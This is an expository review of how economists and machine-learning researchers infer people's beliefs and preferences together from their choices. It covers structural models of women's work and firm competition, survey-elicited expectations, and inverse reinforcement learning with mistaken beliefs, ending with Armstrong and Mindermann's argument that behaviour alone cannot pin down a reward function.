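An and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated people whose preferences and beliefs they had chosen. The simulations with a final period have two actions and three states. The true rewards are −2, 0.4 and 2.1 for one action and zero for the other. Each sample follows between 300 and 2,500 people for six periods, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. They searched for the rewards and beliefs that made the observed choices most likely instead of solving the matrix equation directly, because inverting a nearly singular matrix gives unstable results.

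When the simulated people had mistaken beliefs, an analyst who assumed those beliefs were correct got the rewards badly wrong. The three estimates averaged about −2.54, 0.24 and 2.56, which differ from the truth by 27%, 40% and 22%, and larger samples didn't help. The new estimator, with one belief distribution known, averaged −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13 in samples of 2,500. It also gave the right rewards when beliefs were correct, although in samples of 300 its standard errors were then about a third to a half larger than those of the conventional method.

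It recovered beliefs much less well. With 2,500 people, the standard errors for two believed probabilities were 0.39 and 0.31. Picking a number at random between 0 and 1 would give a standard deviation of 0.29. The estimates were better when the analyst knew the beliefs for a whole action, but the standard errors still ranged from 0.09 to 0.26.

(The working paper appears to swap the labels of two settings. It pairs the simulation in which the analyst knows a whole action's beliefs with the weaker assumption, and the one with a single known distribution with the stronger. The belief matrices in its text also differ from the "true" values in its tables, so the averages for beliefs are hard to interpret. The standard errors don't depend on those values.)

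The invented example shows why beliefs are hard to estimate. If the analyst recorded 31.6% of low-income women working at 59 instead of 30.6%, the estimate of g would rise from 20 to 25 points, and the estimate of k would fall from 40 to 8. The analyst infers beliefs from small changes in choice probabilities, and a sampling error of one percentage point can be as large as those changes.

### What working women seem to expect

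An and colleagues then applied the method to 1,767 women in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the household survey mentioned earlier. They used annual data from before 1997 on women aged 39 to 60, each observed for at least six years. The women were working in 58% of the 23,225 yearly observations. For the one belief that the method takes as known, they assumed that women in high-income households correctly foresee their income if they work.

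The table compares the estimated beliefs about next year's household income with what happened, in percent.

| Income now and choice | Believed: low | Believed: medium | Believed: high | Actual: low | Actual: medium | Actual: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, at home | 39.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 74.7 | 25.0 | 0.2 |
| Low, working | 56.5 | 28.3 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 24.7 | 0.2 |
| Medium, at home | 24.3 | 55.6 | 20.1 | 6.9 | 92.1 | 1.1 |
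| Medium, working | 33.0 | 43.2 | 23.8 | 3.9 | 94.7 | 1.4 |
| High, at home | 45.0 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 0.7 | 23.7 | 75.6 |
| High, working | assumed correct | assumed correct | assumed correct | 0.2 | 29.7 | 70.1 |

The 55.6% quoted earlier as the belief of medium-income women who work comes from the text of the working paper. The paper's table of estimates instead lists 55.6% as their belief about staying at home and 43.2% as their belief about working.

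According to these estimates, women in low-income households are far too optimistic. Those at home think they have a one-in-four chance of reaching the top bracket within a year, but almost none do. Women in high-income households are far too pessimistic about leaving work. They think it brings a 45% chance of falling into the lowest bracket, but the true frequency is below 1%.

An and colleagues also calculated how women would behave with the same rewards but correct beliefs. At age 55, the share of low-income women who work would rise from 45.9% to 47.5%, and the share of medium-income women from 63.0% to 64.6%. Among high-income women it would fall from 65.0% to 61.2%. The researchers conclude that telling low-income women how their incomes are likely to develop might encourage more of them to work, but might not have that effect on high-income women.

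The inferred rewards change less than the beliefs. Under rational expectations, the reward for working is highest among high-income women, at 0.63, compared with 0.50 for medium-income women. With estimated beliefs, it falls to 0.44 for high-income women and rises to 0.57 for medium-income women. The standard errors for high-income women are 0.24 and 0.16 in the two cases, so the data don't clearly establish which group has the higher reward.

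Some of the estimated beliefs are hard to accept. Among women at home, those with high incomes are estimated to see a 45% chance of being poor next year, compared with 39% for those who are already poor. An error in the one assumed belief can't explain the difference, because it would shift both figures equally. The assumed belief is also doubtful. An and colleagues defend it by arguing that high incomes are less uncertain, but in their data about 30% of working women's households leave the high bracket each year, compared with about 5% for the medium bracket.

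The estimates of beliefs also rest on very small changes in behaviour. Each income group has its own reward for working, which absorbs that group's average behaviour, so only changes with age can reveal what women expect. In the fitted model, the share of low-income women who work rises from 45.9% at 55 to 47.6% at 60, with almost all of the change in the last two years. For high-income women, the share falls from 65.0% to 60.9%. Health, a husband's retirement or a pension could easily change women's wish to work by as much at that age, and the model would attribute the effect to beliefs about income. An and colleagues checked that their matrix of changes had full rank, but sampling noise can make a matrix pass this check when it shouldn't, as in the rank test for two environments.

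Another difficulty is that beliefs stay fixed for 21 years. A medium-income woman at home sees her household stay in the same income bracket in more than nine years out of ten, yet at 59 she still puts the chance of staying there at 55.6%. *Relaxing the Rational Expectations Assumption*, a thesis on the same problem, models learning instead. In its example, students revise their beliefs about what they will get from college as they receive grades, and repeatedly decide whether to drop out. This approach is more realistic for people who get regular feedback, but the analyst has to specify how they update their beliefs.

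The study also assumes that all the women have the same beliefs and rewards. An and colleagues argue that women over 39 have enough experience that age and education make little difference to what they expect. That argument fits poorly with the finding that these women are so badly informed despite their experience.

Their theory does allow people to differ. If people fall into a known number of types, an analyst can treat each person's earlier, current and later choices as three noisy measurements of her type. Under further conditions that keep the types distinct, the analyst can use how the three vary together to recover each type's choice probabilities, then apply the method to one type at a time. This would show whether two groups differ in their wants, their beliefs or both, but it can require more years of data.

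The figures above come from the 2018 working paper. In the 2021 version, published in the *Journal of Econometrics*, An and colleagues still conclude that workers do not have rational expectations about income. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports any particular number in the table, but the conclusion still depends on women's taste for work staying constant between ages 39 and 60.

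### Beliefs about a rival

A firm deciding whether to open a shop has to predict what its competitor will do. Economists usually assume the firms are in equilibrium, so that each correctly predicts how likely the other is to take each action. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, show how to test this assumption and, with some additional information, how to recover the firms' beliefs when it fails.

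One approach uses a variable that affects the rival's payoff but not the firm's own. In a study of retail chains, this variable is the rival's store network in the previous year. The rival has already paid to open those stores and can run new ones more cheaply near them, so last year's network affects where it will operate this year. The firm cares only about where the rival's stores are this year. If the firm still responds to last year's network, it must be using that network to predict where the rival will operate.

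A one-period example with invented numbers shows how this helps. Let a chain's log-odds of opening in a town be α − δB, where α is the profit it would make there alone, δ is the profit it loses if the rival opens there too, and B is the probability it assigns to the rival opening. The towns are alike except for their distance from the rival's existing stores.

| Rival's nearest store last year | Rival opens | Chain opens | Chain's log-odds |
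|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 60% | 31% | −0.8 |
| Further away | 40% | 45% | −0.2 |
| Distant | 10% | 52.5% | 0.1 |

If the chain's beliefs were correct everywhere, its log-odds would rise by the same amount for each point that the rival's chance of opening falls, because δ is the same in every town. Between the close towns and the next group, the rival's chance falls by 20 points and the chain's log-odds rise by 0.6, or 0.03 a point. Between that group and the distant towns, the rival's chance falls by 30 points and the chain's log-odds rise by only 0.3, or 0.01 a point. The chain must therefore be wrong about the rival somewhere, and the analyst can conclude this without any information about profits.

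The test doesn't reveal where the chain is wrong. To find out, the analyst must know the chain's beliefs in two of the three groups, because there are two unknown payoffs, α and δ. If the chain is right about the two nearer groups, δ is 3 and α is 1. The log-odds of 0.1 in distant towns then imply that it puts the rival's chance of opening there at 30%, three times the true figure. But if the chain is right about the two farther groups, δ is 1 and α is 0.2, and it must be certain that the rival will open in every close town. Both accounts fit the table perfectly.

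Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that beliefs are correct in markets near the rival's existing stores and leave them unrestricted in unexplored markets further away. This is plausible, since a chain can learn most about its rival where the rival already operates. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, identifies the chains as McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of the British fast-food industry. Aguirregabiria and Magesan find significant evidence of biased beliefs and show that assuming correct beliefs makes competition look much less damaging to profits than it is. The same happens in the invented table, where a straight line through the three points gives a δ of about 1.7, compared with 3 under the first account.

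The exclusion restriction, which separates payoffs from beliefs here, would fail if the rival's older restaurants had already won local customers' loyalty. The rival's network from last year would then directly reduce the chain's profit. The chain would avoid nearby towns partly for that reason, and the analyst would mistake its caution for a belief about what the rival would do.

Aguirregabiria extends the approach to other kinds of competition, including pricing, auctions and investment. The excluded variable may be one firm's input prices, its productivity, its capital stock or whether it is already in the market. Data on prices and quantities also help, because the analyst can use them to estimate a firm's revenue or costs separately and has less to infer from its choices. He reports that studies have found biased beliefs mainly in new markets and after changes in regulation, such as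 the deregulation of American telecommunications and of electricity in Britain and Texas. In such markets firms have had little chance to learn how their rivals behave, so an analyst has less reason to treat any of their beliefs as known. In an earlier version of their work, Aguirregabiria and Magesan allow for this by taking firms' beliefs in a few situations from their stated expectations and inferring the rest from their choices.

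## Asking people what they expect

All the methods for recovering beliefs from choices require assumptions that are hard to check, such as that a person's taste for work stays constant for twenty years. Researchers can instead ask people what they believe. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that research on decisions under uncertainty "cannot prosper on choice data alone" and that economists should use surveys to collect people's beliefs as numerical probabilities.

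Manski illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. The table shows the best offer for a selfish proposer, who maximises his own expected payoff, and for a fair-minded one, who maximises the expected product of the two payoffs.

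| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for everything | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Four of the six combinations lead to an equal split. If proposers also reported their beliefs, an analyst could tell the selfish from the fair-minded in the first and third rows. In the second row both types offer half, so the analyst would need to observe another choice to tell them apart, even knowing their beliefs perfectly. Bellemare and colleagues later asked proposers for these probabilities. Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, report that the model using stated beliefs fitted the offers better than one that assumed rational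 expectations, including offers not used in the estimation.

Economists long refused to use people's answers about what they expect. Manski looked for the evidence behind this refusal and found little beyond some studies from the 1950s and early 1960s, in which answers to vague questions about household finances predicted purchases poorly. An and colleagues rely on choices for a more practical reason. Few data sets include people's expectations, and nobody can now collect them for old ones.

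### How to ask

Phrases like "fairly likely" mean different things to different people. In a pilot poll of 50 people before the American election of 2000, Manski found ten who said they would "probably" vote. Six of them put their chance of voting at 100% and one put it at 40%.

Manski and Jeff Dominitz therefore asked for percentages in their Survey of Economic Expectations. Interviewers first explained the scale and had respondents practise by giving the chance of rain tomorrow. They then asked for the lowest and highest future household income that seemed possible, chose four thresholds based on the answers, and asked for the chance that income would fall below each. Someone who says 20% for $30,000 and 70% for $50,000 gives a 50% chance to an income between the two. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to the four points.

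A dynamic model also needs beliefs about actions that the person may never take, and these are harder to ask about. Dominitz and Manski asked students in Wisconsin to suppose that they had left education after high school, and deliberately gave no reason. A student who imagines *choosing* to leave may also imagine the bad grades that led to the choice, and lower her forecast because of them. The model needs only the effect of leaving. Manski is not certain that the students understood the difference.

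### Putting the answers into a dynamic model

The stated probabilities take the place of the estimated transition probabilities in Bellman's equation. In a model of saving and work that Koşar and O'Dea use as an illustration, the value of being alive at age t is

Vₜ = max [ U + β s̄ₜ₊₁ Ē(Vₜ₊₁) ],

where U is the current reward, s̄ₜ₊₁ is the person's own estimate of her chance of surviving another year, and Ē is an average taken under her other beliefs. The analyst solves the model for many trial values of the preferences and keeps those whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones. Her beliefs may be wrong, as long as she reports them faithfully. The analyst still has to fix the anchor's reward and the distribution of the taste shocks, as under rational expectations.

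Using people's own beliefs can change what an analyst concludes about their preferences. Koşar and O'Dea describe Wang's (2014) finding that smokers underestimate how much smoking shortens their lives. Smokers appeared much less patient when Wang assumed they knew the true risk than when the model used their stated beliefs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose smoking gives pleasure worth 1 now, surviving to the next period is worth 20, and smoking lowers the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. A smoker who knows this and is indifferent about quitting must have a discount factor of 1/(0.1 × 20) = 0.5. If she is indifferent but thinks smoking lowers the chance by only 6 points, her discount factor must be 1/(0.06 × 20) ≈ 0.83.

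Surveys are especially useful when the past is little help in predicting the future. Van der Klaauw and Wolpin (2008) studied how Americans save and retire when they are unsure what Social Security will pay them. Records of past benefits could not show what people expected future governments to do, so the economists used survey answers. They also fitted their model to people's stated chances of working at older ages, because most of the sample had not yet reached 62.

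People's predictions of their own behaviour can also serve as a check. Van der Klaauw (2012) used data on people who, at about 25, had said what work they expected to be doing at 30. A model of teachers' careers fitted only to actual choices gave predictions consistent with these answers. Adding the answers to the data barely changed the estimates of preferences but made them more precise.

### Beliefs about survival and school places

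In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) asked about 4,500 Americans, of six ages from 28 to 78, how likely they were to live at least one, two, five or ten more years. Young people underestimated their chances and old people overestimated them. For example, a 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of living five more years but puts it at 92.8%, while a 68-year-old man has a 71.4% chance of living ten more years but puts it at 82.4%. Men of 68 were about right over shorter periods. Younger people gave more weight to rare events such as plane crashes and animal attacks, and those who gave them the most weight were the most pessimistic.

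Survival multiplies the discount factor in the equation above, so pessimism about survival looks like impatience. The 28-year-old's answer implies an annual survival chance of about 98.5%, compared with a true figure of 99.9%. If his discount factor is 0.95, an analyst who used the actuarial figure would estimate it at about 0.937, a small difference that applies every year.

Heimer and colleagues put the survey beliefs into a standard model of saving over a lifetime and compared the results with those from actuarial tables. With the survey beliefs, the young saved 26% too little and retirees drew down their wealth 27% more slowly, and they report that the model fitted consumption data 88% better. The savings figures are simulated, so they show how much the beliefs would matter if people planned as the model assumes. In the survey, pessimists were more likely to save nothing, even after the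 researchers controlled for income, education, risk tolerance and financial literacy. The researchers are cautious about calling this effect causal.

Measured beliefs can also reverse a policy conclusion. Under some systems for assigning school places, a family does better by listing a less popular school first, so its application depends on both which school it wants and its chances of admission. Kapor and colleagues (2020), as described by Koşar and O'Dea, surveyed families in an American school district about those chances and estimated a model that allowed families to misjudge them. They found that switching to a system in which honest ranking is always the best strategy would make families better off. A planner who assumed that families had correct beliefs would have concluded that the switch would harm them.

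### Rounding, noise and missing answers

People are willing to give percentages and use the whole scale, but Manski notes that they usually round to the nearest 5. This matters most for small probabilities. In the study example, the choices fixed qR at 2. A student who says 50% might mean anything from 48% to 52%, which puts the value of the prize between 3.8 and 4.2. A student who says 5% might mean anything from 3% to 7%, which puts it between 29 and 67. However, people tend to use single percentage points near 0 and 100, which reduces the problem there.

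Answers of 50% are a bigger concern, because some people give them when they have no idea. *What can we learn from the fifties?* examines three waves of the Survey of Economic Expectations and finds that at least 65% of such answers convey no information. Dropping every 50% answer would not solve the problem, since they make up at most 70% of the answers the study identifies as uninformative.

Such answers might explain some of the pessimism about survival. If 13% of 28-year-olds answered 50% because they didn't know and everyone else gave the true 99.4%, the average would be about 93%, close to the figure in the example. Heimer and colleagues partly address this by showing that young people also expected to die too early when asked for an age, but the gap was modest. Women aged 28 expected to live to 84, compared with a projected 86. Uninformative answers can't explain the optimism of the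 old, because they would pull the average down from 71.4%.

Random error causes a different bias. If half the variation in students' stated chances were noise, their choices would seem to respond only about half as much to their beliefs as they really do. The analyst would then underestimate how much they want a prize, valuing it at about 2 when it is worth 4 to them. Manski reports that when one person's stated chance of a gain on a mutual fund was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the gap six months later was on average only 4.3 points. He takes this as a sign that the answers reflect stable beliefs, though they could still contain a lot of noise.

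Comparing people's answers with the facts doesn't show whether a survey has measured their beliefs accurately. Americans interviewed in 1994 put their chance of a burglary in the next year at 16–17% on average, but only 3–5% of those interviewed a year later had suffered one. Their answers about health insurance were nearly right. Teenagers in another survey gave themselves a 20% chance of dying before age 20, about fifty times the true rate. These people may have been wrong about the risks, in which case the surveys recorded their beliefs accurately, or they may have had reasonable beliefs and reported them badly.

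Surveys also collect far fewer beliefs than a dynamic model needs. A model with three income levels and two actions has 12 free probabilities. A woman can report the four that apply at her present income if the interviewer asks what she expects both if she works and if she stays at home. The analyst must take the rest from women at other income levels and assume that she would share their beliefs if she had their income. Many surveys ask only once, so the analyst must also assume that her beliefs stay the same over time.

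Predicting the effects of a new policy also requires a model of how people form beliefs. Koşar and O'Dea point out that without one, the analyst has to assume that the policy leaves beliefs unchanged. Repeated surveys help in building such a model. Hoffman and Burks (2020) used truck drivers' frequent forecasts of the miles they would drive, and found that the drivers learned how productive they were more slowly than Bayes's rule implies.

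### Do people act on the beliefs they report?

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Sastry (2024) warns in *Empirical Evidence and Survey Data* that their answers could be "cheap talk" unless researchers can link them to decisions.

Experimenters sometimes pay for accuracy. Under one rule, a person who reports a probability p loses an amount proportional to (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If she cares only about her expected money, she does best by reporting what she believes. But the payment turns the question into a bet, which brings back the problem of state-dependent utility that unpaid answers avoid. The wife in Tsakas's example values a dollar 81 times as much if her husband recovers. To lose less money in that case, she would report a 90% chance of recovery when she believes it is 10%.

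The better reply is to check whether stated beliefs predict behaviour. Juster (1966) found that people's stated chances of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did. De Bresser (2021) tested whether a model could predict how a Dutch pension reform changed retirement, and Koşar and O'Dea report that the model predicted this better when it used people's own survival beliefs than when it used life tables.

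For *Recovering Ex Ante Returns and Preferences for Occupations Using Subjective Expectations Data*, Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues asked male undergraduates at Duke University what they would earn in various occupations, including ones they might never enter. Follow-up data showed that students tended to enter occupations in which they had expected to gain more. The students made their forecasts before taking a job, so they were not justifying one they already had. But a student who has always wanted to be a doctor may exaggerate what doctors earn, and the analyst would then attribute some of the effect of his preferences to his beliefs.

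### Changing beliefs with information

An experiment can deal with this objection. Suppose a school tells a random half of its students their true chance of winning the prize. If this raises their average belief by 10 percentage points and their log-odds of studying by 0.36, then 0.9 × 0.1 × R = 0.36 and the prize is worth 4. Because the students were chosen at random, the two groups should have the same tastes and habits of misreporting. Wiswall and Zafar (2015) used an information experiment to estimate a model of how students choose a college major.

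Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz (2013), in *Biased perceptions of income distribution and preferences for redistribution*, applied the idea to politics. Their household survey found systematic errors in people's beliefs about their place in the income distribution. They then told some respondents their true rank. They report that those who had overestimated their rank wanted more redistribution after learning the truth. An analyst who assumed correct beliefs would have mistaken some of their earlier reluctance for a dislike of redistribution. However, the study measured support for redistribution through survey answers, not votes. Learning that they rank low may also make people see the income distribution as less fair, which would change their preferences as well as their beliefs.

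Information doesn't always change beliefs. Heimer and colleagues showed half their respondents the actuarial figures for people of about their age and sex, and their answers hardly differed from the other half's. People may reasonably think they differ from the average, but an experiment that doesn't change beliefs can't show whether choices depend on them.

Researchers can also stipulate the odds in a hypothetical question. In the study example, a school could infer how much each student values the prize by asking how likely she would be to study if it were certain, without actually guaranteeing it. Ransom, in *Subjective Expectations and Stated Preferences*, explains how to convert such answers into log-odds and estimate preferences separately for each person. *Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) proves that researchers need at most two stated choices per person to recover how the value of an option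 varies across a population, and applies the method to high-ability students' interest in public-sector jobs in Côte d'Ivoire.

This requires trusting people's predictions about themselves instead of their beliefs about the world. Ransom has never seen stated choices diverge from actual ones in follow-up surveys, but adds that publication bias could explain this. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) finds growing evidence that carefully designed questions predict behaviour, but no consensus on how to correct the biases that remain. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) requires less trust because its model allows for people misjudging or misreporting what they would do. It assumes only that the same hidden traits influence both their answers and their actual choices.

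## Learning both from demonstrations

A mouse can't tell researchers what it expects, and a driver has no time to answer questions in the middle of a turn. Several machine learning groups have therefore tried to infer goals and beliefs together from behaviour alone, mostly between 2015 and 2019. In the same years, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that no such method can succeed without assumptions that the data can't supply.

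### Comparing many possible agents

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, began with a long list of possible agents. Each agent θ has its own utilities, its own beliefs about uncertain facts and its own degree of randomness and impatience. They calculated how likely each agent would be to take the observed actions a, and applied Bayes's rule:

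P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ).

The prior P(θ) is how plausible each combination of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses seemed before anyone observed the agent. The result is a probability for every combination considered.

The agents on the list may discount the future by dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, which creates temptation. Suppose, with invented numbers and k = 1, that a doughnut is worth 10 at once and −8 a step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 4 at once and 4 a step later. A walker starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café. The doughnut is then worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 and the café 4/6 + 4/7 ≈ 1.2, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, two steps from the café, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café only 4/3 + 4/4 ≈ 2.3, so she goes in. A sophisticated agent, unlike a naive one, foresees this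 change and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

Suppose an analyst sees a woman skip a nearby doughnut shop, head towards a café and then turn into a second doughnut shop on the way. If the woman knows where everything is, either her choices are very erratic or she is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than doughnuts, but not so much more that she could resist them.

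A person's behaviour has more possible explanations when she may not know all the facts. Another walker takes a long way round to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The posterior therefore links her preference for noodles to her belief about the shop. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was confident that the shop was open, but reveals nothing about that preference if she thought it was closed.

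Evans and colleagues compared their program with human judges. In three recorded lunches, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the long way round to reach it. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same lunches, 27 (54%) agreed that she preferred the café. That is close to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that people lean towards the café, but it does suggest that many of them did more than count her choices. Evans and colleagues also want a better standard than human judgement, since people and the program could make the same mistake.

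The choice of prior can affect the estimates even after unlimited data. In the study example, the students' choices determined only that qR = 2, where q is the believed chance of winning and R is the value of the prize. Suppose an analyst's prior treats every q from 0 to 1 and every R from 0 to 20 as equally likely. (Evans and colleagues also use uniform priors over limited ranges.) After unlimited data, the analyst's median estimate of q is 32%. If the prior instead limits R to at most 10, the same data give a median of 45%.

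Psychologists use similar calculations to model how people infer each other's mental states. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) builds on a 2017 account by Baker and colleagues, in which an observer infers an agent's goal and its history of beliefs together. The observer's assumptions about how beliefs arise from the state of the world limit which beliefs the agent could have. For example, someone who has just looked into a box presumably knows what is in it. The 2024 study goes further and assumes that the agent knows everything, so the observer has to infer only the agent's goal and the state of the world.

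*MMToM-QA* (2024), a test for AI systems, includes agents with false beliefs. For example, if someone looking for an object walks past a container, fails to find the object elsewhere and still doesn't go back, she probably thinks it isn't in the container. But each question is about the goal given a belief, or about a belief given the goal, which is easier than inferring both when neither is given.

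### Fitting rewards and beliefs in one calculation

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the full problem. From demonstrations alone, an analyst has to estimate the reward function r, the agent's beliefs b and the true transition probabilities p. They look for the values that make the whole record most likely, which means maximising the sum, over all recorded steps, of

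log π(a|s) + log p(s′|s,a).

Rewards and beliefs affect only the first term, through the policy π. The second term measures how well the model predicts what happened next, and it depends only on p. Observed outcomes therefore help the analyst learn how the world works, but not what the agent believed. The analyst still has to infer both rewards and beliefs from the same choices.

Herman and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by setting b equal to p. The expert's choices then become evidence about the world. If an expert walks around a wood, the wood is probably hard to cross, even if no one in the record tried. They tested the idea with a simulated traveller on a map made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% in forest. Their method needed far fewer demonstrations than two standard ones, and it predicted behaviour better on a second map.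 These gains come from assuming rational expectations, and the simulated traveller had no mistaken beliefs for the method to find.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a problem with estimating beliefs that can differ from the truth and are otherwise unconstrained. The fitting procedure makes the expert's actions look attractive both by raising the reward and by changing the beliefs so that those actions seem to lead to better states. The analyst then can't distinguish a truly high reward from false optimism. The paper addresses this by using a prior to regularise the estimates.

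Expectations about other agents pose the same problem, and *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) again fixes them in advance. It infers a separate reward function for each of several interacting animals, assuming that each animal's expectations about the others match how the others actually behaved. The paper leaves joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work and claims only that its rewards are compatible with the behaviour.

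They applied the method to five pairs of mice in which both mice had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair one mouse led and the other followed, and the followers seemed to value being close to their partner more than the leaders did. A follower may like company, or it may have learned that the leader usually heads for the right place. The fitted rewards have separate terms for each mouse's position and for the distance between them, so the distance term could stand in for the requirement that both mice reach the same zone.

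### Learning beliefs on tasks with known goals

An analyst can also learn someone's beliefs on tasks where the goal is known, then use those beliefs to infer the person's goals on other tasks. Suppose a player wrongly believes that a joystick's left and right are reversed. When told to steer left, she pushes it right, which reveals her mistake. If she later pushes it right without instructions, the analyst can infer that she wants to go left. An analyst who assumed her beliefs were correct would infer that she wants to go right.

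*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm. It searches for the beliefs about the controls under which a person's recorded actions are most likely, given the known rewards and the logit model.

One task is not enough, because the algorithm can explain every action by assuming that the player expected it to lead straight to the target. With several targets this explanation fails, since a player can't expect the same button, pressed in the same place, to take her to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried a second restriction, in which the player may confuse the buttons but must expect each one to do what some button, or a mixture of buttons, really does.

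In simulations, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. A standard method that used these beliefs recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations. A variant of the method of Herman and colleagues, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, beat random guessing but did much worse than the standard method.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. A computer assistant replaced each command with the one that would best produce the movement the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried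 out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This shows that the assistance worked, but not that players had false beliefs about the speed of the game. A player who knew exactly how fast the lander falls but couldn't react in time might make the same mistakes. She would also benefit from the assistance, which reduced the average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. An assistant can help whichever explanation is right, but telling players the true speed would help only those who were wrong about it.

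Mistaken beliefs can even help an analyst who knows about them to infer an agent's preferences. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so its choice doesn't show which reward it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

### Learning how a person plans

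*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show what can go wrong when an analyst assumes the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who attributes this to impatience may infer that she enjoys writing through the night, when in fact she misjudged how long the work would take.

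Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data. They used a neural network whose structure imitates repeated use of Bellman's equation. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once it has been trained to behave like the demonstrator, the analyst can infer a reward by adjusting the reward input until the network's policy matches the observed one.

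Researchers have assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments, and have tried two ways to start training a model of that planning. In the first, they know the rewards on some tasks and train the planner on those first. In the second, they know no rewards, so they first train the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjust the planner and the rewards together.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids, and some were overconfident about where their moves would take them. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal agent would collect if it pursued the inferred reward.

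| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal behaviour | Network assumes noisy choices | Planner learned on known rewards | Both learned, near-optimal start | Both learned, no such start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 3 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 3 |
| Noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 3 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 | 3 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 3 |

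Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, but it hardly helped with mistaken beliefs. For overconfident demonstrators, the better fixed assumption did about as well as the better learned planner. The gains were clearest for noisy agents that discounted hyperbolically. The test may have been too easy to show much about beliefs, because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, even if it misjudged the route.

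Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. When they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, it scored about 98% for both optimal and overconfident demonstrators. But it scored only 9% for the two noisy types in the table, and its average over all 12 types was 72%, below both learned planners. The conclusion therefore holds for demonstrators without noise. The loss from inaccuracy also reflects the networks available in 2019, so better networks should reduce it.

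In the last column, joint training without a near-optimal start recovered almost none of the reward, yet it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. For overconfident demonstrators, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 64% with the near-optimal start. An analyst who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

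### Why any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, had given a general reason to expect this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains her beliefs, biases and errors. The pair fits her behaviour if the planner turns the reward into the observed policy, that is, if p(R) = π. They assume the analyst knows the environment and policy completely, so a failure to separate R from p cannot be due to a lack of data.

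Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

They then ask how badly a machine could serve someone whose reward function it doesn't know. A policy's regret is again its shortfall from the best policy, here measured by the person's true reward. Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that, for any policy π the machine chooses,

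max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

In words, for some possible reward the machine's regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward.

The reason is that every reward function has an opposite. Take the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and suppose they earn 10 and −10, so the worst regret is 20. A policy that earns 2 has a regret of 8. If the person's true reward is the exact opposite, the same policy earns −2 and the best earns 10, so its regret is 12. The two regrets always add up to 20, so one of them must be at least 10. This is a worst case over all rewards, and a machine with good reason to think one of the two rewards unlikely can expect to do much better.

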